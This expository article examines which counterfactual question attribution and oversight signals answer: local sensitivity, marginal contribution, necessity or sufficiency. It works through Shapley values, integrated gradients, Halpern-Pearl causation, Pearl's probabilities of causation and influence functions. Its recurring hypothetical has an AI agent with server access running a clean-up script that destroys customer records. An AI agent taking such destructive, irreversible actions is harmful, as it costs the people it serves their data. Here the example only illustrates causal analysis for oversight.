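# Which Counterfactual Question Does an Oversight Signal Answer?

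## Four meanings of "this caused that"

An oversight signal is a score or measurement that people or automated monitors use to judge, correct or train an AI system. Many of these signals are used to find causes. An engineer may want to know which training example caused a bad answer, or which action caused an AI agent to fail at a task. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing one action after another. A method scores each example or action, and the engineer treats those with high scores as causes.

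Whether that is right depends on what "cause" means. Researchers in causal inference have given exact definitions to several meanings of the word. Under those definitions, two correct measurements of what caused a single event can disagree completely.

Suppose an agent with access to a company's servers runs a clean-up script, and the customer records are lost. A monitor flags the script with the message "this step caused the failure". This could mean that a slightly more aggressive script would have done slightly more damage (local sensitivity), or that the script added to whatever damage the agent's other steps had done (marginal contribution). It could also mean that the records would still exist if the agent had skipped the script (necessity), or that the script would have destroyed them without any other step (sufficiency).

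Different jobs call for different readings, as *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for online communities. A moderator reviewing a thread that turned abusive wants to know whether the first hostile comment was necessary, meaning that the thread would have stayed civil without it. A platform designer choosing a tool wants to know whether the tool is sufficient, meaning that it will reliably produce the desired result. The engineer with the lost records has reason to ask both questions, the first to explain this loss and the second to help decide whether to ban such scripts everywhere.

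### Interventions, counterfactuals and estimands

The definitions start from a causal model, which Galhotra and Halpern (2024) describe in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* as a set of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, for example "the records are lost if the script runs and no backup exists". Background variables take their values from outside the model.

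An intervention sets a factor to a chosen value from outside, instead of observing the value it happens to take. In the model, this means replacing the factor's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation alone. Observation can make a harmless script look harmful. If the agent uses clean-up scripts mainly on servers that are already failing, runs with a script will end badly more often than runs without one. Forcing the agent to use or skip the script removes the link between the server's condition and the use of the script.

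A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. We evaluate it by keeping the background conditions of the actual case, making the intervention, and solving the equations again.

An estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants to estimate, as opposed to the method for estimating it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper on research into the internal workings of AI models, urges researchers to state their estimand and the class of interventions they have in mind. A question like "Is this the honesty feature?" doesn't specify the estimand or the interventions.

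Now some notation. Let a = 1 when factor A is present and a = 0 when it is absent, and let b do the same for factor B. Values in between stand for weaker versions of a factor. The score f(a, b) runs from 0 (no harm) to 1 (full harm). Both factors are present and the harm occurred, so a = b = 1 and f(1, 1) = 1. The four questions about A are these:

- Local sensitivity is how fast the score changes under a very small change to A, starting from the actual situation. It is the slope of f in the direction of a, at a = b = 1.
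- Marginal contribution is how much the score changes when A joins a stated set of other factors. If the set is empty, it is f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). If the set contains B, it is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1).
- Necessity means that the harm occurred with A present and would not have occurred without it. This holds if f(0, 1) = 0.
- Sufficiency means that, where A and the harm are both absent, introducing A would bring the harm about. Starting from a situation with neither factor, this holds if f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 0) = 1.

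Whether A is sufficient for the harm depends on what is already present. If the harm needs both A and B, introducing A produces it only when B is already there. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with a stricter definition, under which a feature value is sufficient only if it produces the outcome whatever values the other features take.

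In propositional logic, whenever x is necessary for y, y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that this does not hold for causes. Oxygen may be a necessary cause of a fire, but lighting a fire does not produce oxygen.

### One harm, two structures

Suppose A and B are two scripts that each wipe both the live database and its backup. Either script is enough to lose the records, and the score is f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This is overdetermination, where two or more factors are present and each would have produced the outcome alone.

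In a variant of the story, A deletes only the live database and B deletes only the backup. The records are gone only if the agent does both, and the score is f = ab. The log looks much the same in both stories, with two deletions and one loss.

| Quantity | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | ab |
| Slope in a, at a = b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score after removing A | 1 | 0 |
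| Score with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

When either script alone can do all the damage, the slope in a is 1 − b, which is 0 because B is there. A is then sufficient for the harm but not necessary, since removing it changes nothing. When the harm needs both deletions, the slope is b, which is 1. A is then necessary but not sufficient, since removing it saves the records but A alone does no harm.

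The last row of the table holds the Shapley value, a 1953 idea from game theory for dividing the value of a game among its players. Researchers now use it widely to explain model predictions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes the calculation as a random process. The factors join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the change in the score when it joins. A factor's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders, also called its average marginal contribution.

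With two factors there are only two orders, and the Shapley value of A is

½ [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)].

The first bracket is what A does alone, which tests sufficiency. The second is what removing A would undo, which tests necessity. The brackets are 1 and 0 when either script alone is enough to cause the harm, and 0 and 1 when the harm needs both. The average is 1/2 in both cases, so the Shapley values alone can't distinguish them. An engineer who reads "1/2" as "half of the harm would have gone away without this step" is wrong in both cases, because removing the step prevents none of the harm in the first and all of it in the second.

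The Shapley value gives equal credit to factors with interchangeable roles, and the credits must add up to the total change in the score. These two rules are enough to give each factor 1/2 here. With ten interchangeable factors, each would get 1/10, whether any one of them is enough to cause the harm or all ten are needed.

A second number can distinguish these cases. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal also assign a value to each pair of factors, which for two factors is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0). It is −1 when either factor alone is enough to cause the harm and +1 when the harm needs both. A negative value means the factors are redundant, and a positive value means they depend on each other. Including these values makes the report longer, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of factors.

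Some of the four questions coincide in special cases. Removing one factor from the complete set tests whether it is necessary and also gives its marginal contribution when it is added last. The Shapley value can differ from this result because it also averages over orders in which the factor is added earlier. *MinShap* (2026) illustrates this with a chain in which one variable affects the outcome only through two later ones. The first variable adds no information once the later ones are known, but its Shapley value is still positive because of the orders in which it comes first.

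In a small example from Mothilal and colleagues, a feature gets credit for a model's output even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The model outputs yes if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and all three features equal 1. Removing x₁ flips the output, but removing x₂ does not, because the other two features still add up to 0.5. Nor is x₂ sufficient, since it contributes only 0.1 by itself. Yet when the features are added one at a time, x₂ tips the output to yes in one of the six possible orders (x₁, then x₂, then x₃), so its Shapley value is 1/6.

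The same thing happens in practice. Mothilal and colleagues studied models trained on three standard datasets about income and credit. They ranked the input features with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. To test whether a feature was necessary, they varied only that feature and looked for changes that flipped the prediction. To test whether it was sufficient, they held it fixed and varied the others. The top-ranked features often failed both tests. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three flipped more predictions than changing any of the top three.

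All of these questions are about one event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes such questions of actual causality from general claims like "smoking causes lung cancer", which scientists mostly study. The standard measure for a general claim is the average treatment effect, the mean change in outcome when researchers switch a factor from absent to present across a population. It is written E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)], where Y is the outcome, E is the mean and "do" marks an intervention.

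Suppose B occurs in nine out of ten of the agent's runs, independently of A. If either script is enough to cause the harm, A makes a difference only in the one run in ten without B, so its average effect is 0.1. If the harm needs both scripts, A's average effect is 0.9. If B instead occurs in half of all runs, both averages are 0.5 and the stories again look alike. The average treatment effect of A therefore depends partly on how common B is. We can't tell from it what A did on a particular night. Where chance plays a part, even the answer for that night becomes a probability of necessity or of sufficiency.

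### A necessary cause with a slope of zero

In both stories so far, the slope in a equals the drop in the score from removing A, because each score is linear in a when b is fixed. Most AI systems are not linear in this way, so the two quantities can differ.

The score min(1, 2x) depends on a single factor, x, and rises twice as fast as x until it reaches 1. At x = 1 the slope is 0, because the score is flat there, but setting x to 0 takes the score from 1 to 0. The factor is the only cause, and the harm would vanish without it, yet its local sensitivity is zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses an example of this kind to explain saturation, which it calls a central obstacle to understanding neural networks.

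Saturation and overdetermination can occur together. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows a small network with two inputs, both at 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the slope is also zero, so neither nudging an input nor removing a single one identifies a cause.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treat the zero slope as a defect. They require a feature to get a nonzero score whenever changing it alone, from a baseline value to its actual value, changes the prediction. They call this requirement "sensitivity", although it is much closer to necessity than to a slope. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. For min(1, 2x), with x going from 0 to 1, the slope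 is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1 and the distance is 1, so the score is 1, which equals the drop in output when the feature is removed.

With two factors, integrated gradients has the same problem as the Shapley value, because it gives each factor half the credit whether either one suffices for the harm or both are needed. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope in a falls steadily from 1 to 0 in the first case and rises from 0 to 1 in the second, so it averages 1/2 in both. The two methods can also give different results. For the score min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

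Slopes can still be useful. In an image-recognition network, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan took 100 images and, for each, switched off one at a time the ten filters (groups of related neurons) that their own measure ranked highest. The slope multiplied by the filter's activity had a correlation of 0.92 with the resulting drop in the score, higher than any other measure they tried. Fully removing one filter among thousands may be a small enough change for the slope to predict its effect. But this result comes from one network and would need to be checked again in others.

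### When the "but for" test fails

Lawyers have long used necessity as their ordinary test of causation, asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. The test fails when the harm is overdetermined. If scripts A and B each wipe everything, the records would still have been lost had either one not run. By the "but for" test, neither script caused the loss, which leaves it without a cause.

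Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, reply with a broader definition of an actual cause. Their own example has two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match would burn it down. They keep the "but for" question but allow it under changed circumstances. In outline, A is an actual cause of the harm under three conditions:

- A and the harm both occurred.
- There is some way to hold other factors at chosen values such that, in that setting, the harm occurs with A and does not occur without it. Holding those factors there, or only some of them, must not disturb the process by which A led to the harm.
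- A contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of the fire.

For the two scripts, if we hold B at 0, contrary to fact, then f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 0) = 1. The harm then depends on A, so A is an actual cause. By symmetry, B is too. When the harm needs both deletions, B can stay at its real value of 1, and both are again causes. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes a "but for" cause as the special case in which nothing else is held fixed.

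The definition matches the intuition that each arsonist caused the fire, but like the Shapley value, it gives the same result for both structures. Halpern's 2015 revision distinguishes them by allowing other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values. When either script suffices, removing A while B is held at 1 changes nothing, so A is no longer a cause by itself. The cause is the pair, and each script is part of it. When the harm requires both deletions, each is still a cause by itself.

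A well-known objection to the original definition involves a bodyguard. An assassin has poison but decides not to use it. The bodyguard, who knows nothing of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival. Under the 2005 definition it did, because one may hold the poison at "present", contrary to fact, and survival then depends on the antidote.

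The objection is serious because the bodyguard case has the same equations as the two scripts. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. If a stands for "no poison" and b for "antidote", the score for survival is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), with a = b = 1. People call each arsonist a cause of the fire but don't call the antidote a cause of survival, so no rule based only on the equations can match both judgments. A content filter is in the bodyguard's position on a day when nobody sends anything harmful.

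Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, accepts that this kind of case exposes a "serious defect" and adds information about what is normal, so that far-fetched circumstances do not count. Under the 2015 revision, even without that addition, the antidote is only part of a cause, which also includes the absence of poison. Halpern finds this result not so unreasonable but grants that intuitions may differ. Adding normality seems workable for coffee and poison but is harder for an AI agent, since somebody has to decide which of its possible actions are normal.

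Verdicts also depend on which variables the model contains. Under the 2015 revision, the match and the lightning in an overdetermined fire are each only part of a cause. But suppose the model also has variables that record whether the fire was started by the match only, by lightning only, or by both. If "match only" is held at its actual value, false, then removing the lightning leaves no way for the fire to start, so lightning becomes a full cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a feature because it lets people argue about which model describes the case better. An overseer who receives a verdict without the model cannot judge whether a different model would describe the case better.

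### What replaces the factor, and what stays fixed

Removing a factor means putting something else in its place, and each replacement defines a different counterfactual. In the lost-records example, the engineer could replace the clean-up script with no action, a request for human approval, or whatever the agent would choose if it tried again.

The saturated score min(1, 2x) shows how much a factor's measured effect can depend on the baseline that replaces it. At x = 1, replacing x with 0 removes the whole effect, so x is necessary relative to that baseline. Replacing it with 0.25 removes half. Replacing it with 0.5, which might be the average value of x across the data, removes nothing, so x is irrelevant relative to the average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest a baseline at which the model's prediction is neutral, such as a black image for object recognition, but tabular data seldom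 has such a baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally shift the result.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts the common choices for Shapley values into three kinds. An analyst can replace a removed feature with one fixed reference value, with values drawn from a reference distribution regardless of the other features, or with values that are likely given the features still present. The third option, called conditional, keeps the inputs realistic. It agrees with the second only if the features are statistically independent, which real features rarely are.

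Suppose that A and B always occur together, in half of all cases, and that the harm depends on B alone. Intervening on A doesn't change the harm, so A should get no credit. Under the conditional approach, however, learning that A is present reveals that B is too, which raises the expected harm from 1/2 to 1. A therefore gets a credit of 1/2 if it comes first in the order and 0 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1/4, even though A plays no part in the harm. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found such cases both in theory and in practice, with credit going to features that the model never uses. They point out that the well-known proof that the Shapley value is the unique fair method gives little reassurance, because different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results.

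The choice of what to hold fixed while the factor changes is just as important. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that checks credit only for male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man with the same bad credit, the bank would have checked it and still rejected her. If she were a woman with good credit, the bank would have rejected her without checking. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the "but for" test. SHAP, by contrast, tends to split responsibility roughly evenly between the two.

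But the bank never looked at her credit, so her credit cannot be why it refused her. This is preemption, in which one possible cause cuts off another before it can act, whereas in overdetermination both causes act. To show the difference, Urbaniak and colleagues also hold fixed that Alice did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed a credit check would have received the loan, so her gender was a cause of the refusal. No fact about the case, held fixed in the same way, makes her credit a cause.

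## A drug lawsuit: a small average effect and a certain individual cause

The bank that turned Alice down followed a known rule, so we could work out what it would have done with a different applicant. Nobody has such a rule for a patient who took a drug and died. We never see what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, so we have to infer from what happened to other people whether the drug was necessary for the death.

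In 2014, more than three thousand women in the United States sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) explains that the women had to establish both general causation, meaning that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and specific causation, meaning that it had caused the diabetes of the particular women in court. The court ruled that the women had not shown general causation for the three lower doses, left the question open for the highest dose, and found that nobody could establish specific causation in the two test cases.

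Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, use a more everyday example. Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take an aspirin. A good trial in which headaches cleared up within half an hour for 30% of people with aspirin and 12% without it gives her most of what she needs to decide. If she takes the aspirin and the headache goes away, the trial is much less help in working out whether the aspirin was the cause, because 12% of people recover without aspirin and Ann may be one of them.

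### Three probabilities of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned necessity and sufficiency into probabilities that apply to questions like Ann's. For each case, let Y₁ be the outcome it would have with the factor and Y₀ the outcome it would have without it, where 1 means harm and 0 means no harm. A and Y are what actually happened: A = 1 if the factor was present, and Y = 1 if the harm occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, give these definitions:

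- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1). Among cases with both the factor and the harm, it is the share in which the harm would not have occurred without the factor.
- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0). Among cases with neither, it is the share in which introducing the factor would have brought about the harm.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0). It is the share of all cases in which the harm occurs with the factor and does not occur without it.

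A randomized experiment can show how common harm is with and without a factor, but not how often a case harmed with the factor would also have been harmed without it. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes an imaginary trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. The trial results would look the same either way, however many patients took part.

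### Outcome rates of 0.9 and 0.6

Suppose that engineers decide at random which of an agent's runs include the clean-up script. Runs with the script lose the customer records 90% of the time, and runs without it lose them 60% of the time, so the average treatment effect is 0.3. In some runs the script might even save the records, for example by freeing disk space just before a server would have crashed. If q is the share of such runs, the two loss rates determine all the other shares:

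| Type of run | With the script | Without it | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost either way | lost | lost | 0.6 − q |
| Script causes the loss | lost | safe | 0.3 + q |
| Script prevents the loss | safe | lost | q |
| Safe either way | safe | safe | 0.1 − q |

The simplest assumption, called monotonicity, is that the script never prevents a loss, so q = 0. PNS is then 0.3, the same as the average effect. Because the assignment was random, runs with the script contain the same mix of types as runs without it. Out of 100 runs with the script, 90 lose the records, and 30 of those would have kept them without it, so PN is 30/90, or 1/3. Out of 100 runs without the script, 40 keep the records, and 30 of those would have lost them with it, so PS is 30/40, or 3/4.

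If we drop the assumption, q can be anything from 0 to 0.1, since no share in the table can be negative. PNS is 0.3 + q, so it is between 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing by 0.9 puts PN between 0.33 and 0.44, and dividing by 0.4 puts PS between 0.75 and 1. More runs would give better estimates of the two loss rates but not narrow these ranges, because every q from 0 to 0.1 fits the same rates.

The same reasoning works for any randomly assigned factor. If p₁ is the rate of harm with the factor and p₀ is the rate without it, PNS is at least p₁ − p₀ (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. Dividing these limits by p₁ gives the limits on PN, and dividing them by 1 − p₀ gives the limits on PS.

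When the factor raises the risk, the lower limit on PN is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk p₁/p₀. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees that PN is above one half and so meets the "more probable than not" standard. Ann's relative "risk" of recovery with aspirin is 2.5, which is above this threshold, so the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is at least 0.6, provided that the trial's results apply to her. Dawid and colleagues warn that a relative risk below 2 does not show that PN is below one half, since 1 − 1/RR is only a lower limit.

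### Mr. A and the drug

Tian and Pearl's example of a lawsuit, with invented data, shows how far PN can exceed that limit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and his side sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer points to a trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. Mr. A's side replies that the trial describes patients in general, whereas he chose the drug himself, and produces a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it.

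| Deaths per 1,000 | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Trial (random assignment) | 16 | 14 |
| Survey (patients' own choice) | 2 | 28 |

Together, the two rows imply that PN is 1, so the drug was certainly necessary for Mr. A's death. Neither row seems to help the plaintiff on its own. The relative risk in the trial is only 1.14, and the formula 1 − 1/RR gives 0.125. In the survey, the people who took the drug died far less often than those who did not.

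To see why, take 2,000 patients, of whom 1,000 would choose the drug and 1,000 would avoid it, as the paper's calculation assumes. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would die if none of them took the drug. According to the survey, 28 of the 1,000 avoiders die without it. The avoiders account for all 28 deaths, so nobody who would choose the drug would have died without it. Two of the people who chose it did die. They would therefore have lived if they had not taken it, and so would Mr. A.

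In general, the share of patients who choose the drug but would die without it is P(Y₀ = 1) − P(A = 0, Y = 1). At worst, all of these patients are among the users who died. The remaining deaths among users must then be due to the drug, so

PN ≥ [P(A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1) + P(A = 0, Y = 1)] / P(A = 1, Y = 1) = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] / P(A = 1, Y = 1).

The survey has 30 deaths among 2,000 people, so P(Y = 1) is 0.015. The trial gives P(Y₀ = 1) = 0.014, and users who died make up 0.001 of the survey. The lower bound is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1, as the paper reports.

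Tian and Pearl explain the pattern by supposing that terminally ill patients avoid the drug. The drug is no more dangerous for people who choose it than for people who avoid it. If all 2,000 patients took it, 32 would die. Subtracting the 2 deaths among users leaves 30 among avoiders, compared with 28 if the avoiders go without. The drug therefore adds 2 deaths per 1,000 in both groups. Every death among the users can be traced to the drug because none of them would have died without it, while the extra deaths among the avoiders are hard to distinguish from the many others.

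Neither the trial nor the survey alone puts limits on PN for people who choose for themselves. The trial's control group mixes would-be users with would-be avoiders. The survey separates them but has no data on how users would fare without the drug. Subtracting the avoiders' contribution, known from the survey, from the control group's result gives that missing number. Mueller and Pearl attribute the benefit of combining the two sources to people's "whims", which often reflect hidden facts about their health. Researchers usually consider such hidden differences a nuisance because they bias comparisons between users and non-users, but here they make the survey informative.

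PS is much lower. Of the 1,000 avoiders, 972 survive without the drug and 28 die. If all 1,000 took it, 30 would die. If all 30 are among the 972 survivors, PS is 30/972, or 0.031. At least 2 of the 30 must be, because only 28 avoiders die without the drug, so PS is at least 2/972, or 0.002. The drug was certainly necessary for Mr. A's death, but it would kill at most about 3% of the people who have survived without it. Mr. B, another of Tian and Pearl's characters, has survived without the drug and wonders whether to start taking it. His risk could be almost twice the 1.6% death rate in the trial.

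### What the verdict depends on

Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers, and that the verdict holds "barring sample errors". The verdict is very sensitive to small errors. If 15 people per 1,000 had died in the control group instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would have been 0, and PN could have had any value from 0 to 1. With 13 deaths, the trial and the survey would have contradicted each other. The verdict also depends on the even split between users and avoiders. If 52% of patients chose the drug and the death rates stayed the same, the bound would drop to 0.46, and at 55% it would be 0.

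The bound is this fragile because its formula divides by P(A = 1, Y = 1), which is 0.001, so any error in the numerator becomes a thousand times larger. The caption of the paper's table gives the counts in thousands, which would mean a million people in each group, but even then the standard error of the bound would be about 0.14. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* that 1,921 experimental and 1,921 observational cases are enough to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05. For PN and PS, their method requires denominators well away from zero, and the lawsuit's denominator of 0.001 hardly meets that requirement.

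Even with perfect estimates, the argument needs two assumptions. The first, called consistency, is that a patient's outcome would be the same whether the patient chose the drug or a researcher assigned it. The second is that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, find the second assumption highly implausible. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in two parts with nearly identical protocols. The patients in each part still differed markedly at the start, and those who received the same drug, lumiracoxib, had different results. A trial and a market survey are likely to differ much more.

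One remedy is to collect both kinds of data in a single study. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) uses a design that randomly assigns some people to a treatment and lets others choose, so that everyone comes from one population. The design still assumes consistency, which would fail if, for example, people did better because they got the treatment they wanted. Engineers could use the same design for an AI agent by forcing the clean-up script in some runs, forbidding it in others, and letting the agent choose in the rest.

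Extra information about the cases can also narrow the bounds. Deja cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which grouping the patients by characteristics recorded before treatment lowered the upper limit on PNS from 0.237 to 0.168. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the bounds using partial knowledge of which variables affect which.

### Explaining an event and choosing a policy

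Mueller and Pearl think these probabilities should also guide decisions about what to do next. In their main example, also hypothetical, 49% of both men and women in a trial survive a deadly disease with a drug, and 21% survive without it. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among men, 70% survive in both groups.

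Combining the two sources as in the lawsuit shows that the drug would save 28% of women and kill none. Among men, it would save 49% and kill 21%. The trial could detect only the difference between the share saved and the share killed, which is 28 percentage points for both sexes. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation, whereas men have a serious risk to weigh.

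Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". If a doctor knows only that a patient is a man, the patient's chance of survival is 49% with treatment and 21% without it. A doctor who counts each death caused by the drug as three times as bad as a missed rescue would withhold it from men, and more of them would die. Dawid and Senn seem to be right about that decision, since the average effect already counts the men whom the drug would kill. But in the survey, men who choose for themselves survive 70% of the time, which is better than treating all of them or none. Something that guides their choice also predicts how they will respond, and both sides agree that it would help to know what it is.

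Dawid and Musio see no need for counterfactuals in choosing a treatment, but they accept that something of the kind appears unavoidable when asking what caused a past event. These two questions can have very different answers. Banning the clean-up script would cut the loss rate from 90% to 60% in the runs that now use it, which is a strong reason for a ban. But PN is at most 0.44, so for any one loss in those runs, the records would more likely than not have been lost anyway. The opposite is true of Mr. A's drug, which has a tiny average effect but was certainly the cause in his case.

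### The same names for other quantities

Definitions of "probability of necessity" vary, so it helps to check which one a source uses. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, which explains the predictions of AI models, defines the probability of sufficiency as P(outcome | factor) and the probability of necessity as P(factor | outcome). The paper likens these to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts the outcome whenever the factor is present. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual outcomes that it predicts.

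Suppose that 100 of 200 runs include the clean-up script, and that the records are lost in 90 of those runs and 60 of the others. Of the 150 losses, 90 involve the script, so necessity in this sense is 0.6. Sufficiency is 90 out of 100, or 0.9. Each number in the table below is the correct answer to a different question.

| Question about the script | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it raise the loss rate? | Average treatment effect | 0.3 |
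| It ran and the records were lost. Would they have survived without it? | Pearl's PN | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| It did not run and the records survived. Would it have destroyed them? | Pearl's PS | 0.75 to 1 |
| What share of losses involve it? | P(factor given outcome) | 0.6 |
| What share of runs with it end in a loss? | P(outcome given factor) | 0.9 |

The last two rows are useful for prediction. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the script runs would catch 60% of the losses, and 90% of its alarms would be correct. Pearl's PN concerns removing the factor from cases that have it, while his PS concerns adding it to cases that lack it. This distinction also matters when testing the reward models used to train AI systems.

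Banning the script would prevent only 30 of the 150 losses, or a fifth, because 120 of the 200 runs would lose the records even without it. The 0.6 is therefore not the share of losses that a ban would prevent. The 0.6 also depends on how often the agent uses the script. If only one run in ten included it, the figure would fall to 0.14, although the script would be just as destructive. A script with no effect would still score 0.9 for sufficiency in a system that loses the records 90% of the time regardless.

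The paper shows that its definitions can reproduce Pearl's quantities if the cases it counts are counterfactual, meaning that each records what would have happened to a real case if the factor had been switched. Pearl's necessity then becomes the sufficiency of the factor's absence for the absence of the harm.

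## Removing one training example: what influence functions estimate

Nobody could rerun Mr. A's illness without the drug, but AI developers can delete a training example and train the model again to see what it would have been like without that example. This is called leave-one-out retraining. It measures the example's marginal contribution to the full dataset and tests whether the example was necessary for a behaviour.

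Scoring a million examples by retraining without each one would mean training a million more models. Influence functions avoid this by using derivatives of the existing model to estimate how it would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. The result is a local sensitivity, but people usually read it as a prediction of the effect of retraining without that example.

### From a small reweighting to a full removal

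Training a model means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, written together as θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over all N examples, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). To remove z gradually, we subtract a growing share of its loss:

Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0, z has its full weight. At ε = 1/N, its loss has dropped out of the average, so minimising Q amounts to training without z. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise Q for a given ε. The derivation then takes four steps:

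1. At a minimum, the slope of Q is zero in every direction, so ∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0. The gradient ∇ is the list of slopes, one for each parameter.
2. This equation holds for every small ε, so we can differentiate it with respect to ε. At ε = 0, the result is H · dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂.
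3. Solving for the rate of change gives dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
4. If the parameters keep moving at this initial rate all the way to ε = 1/N, they end up at θ̂ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient gives the direction in which the parameters move when z is removed, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the Hessian's role as the "resistance" of the other training points. Removing z moves the parameters only slightly where the loss curves sharply, but can move them a long way where it is nearly flat.

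The simplest model to try this on is a mean. We fit a single parameter θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, using the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their mean, 4. At that θ, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated θ after removing the 10 is 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. Refitting without the 10 gives 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The gap comes from treating a full removal as a small reweighting. The exact path is θ(ε) = (4 − 10ε)/(1 − ε). Its slope is −6 at the start and about −10.7 when the 10 is fully removed, but the estimate uses only the starting slope. For a mean, the estimated change is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is three quarters with four numbers and 99.9999% with a million.

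Developers usually care about a model's behaviour more than its parameters, for example its loss on a test case. This takes a second approximation, which multiplies the estimated parameter change by the slope of the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive result means that removing z would make the model worse on the test case, so z was helpful. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard estimate replaces a finite step with two first-order approximations. The second can also be inaccurate. With a mean of 4, a test value of 2 has a loss of ½(4 − 2)² = 2. The formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.5) = −3, which would leave an impossible loss of −1, while the true loss after the removal is 0.

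### Close agreement, then poor agreement

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into wide use in machine learning. They first tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum when suitably regularised. They trained the classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and picked a test image it misclassified. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that error and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss on the test image matched closely.

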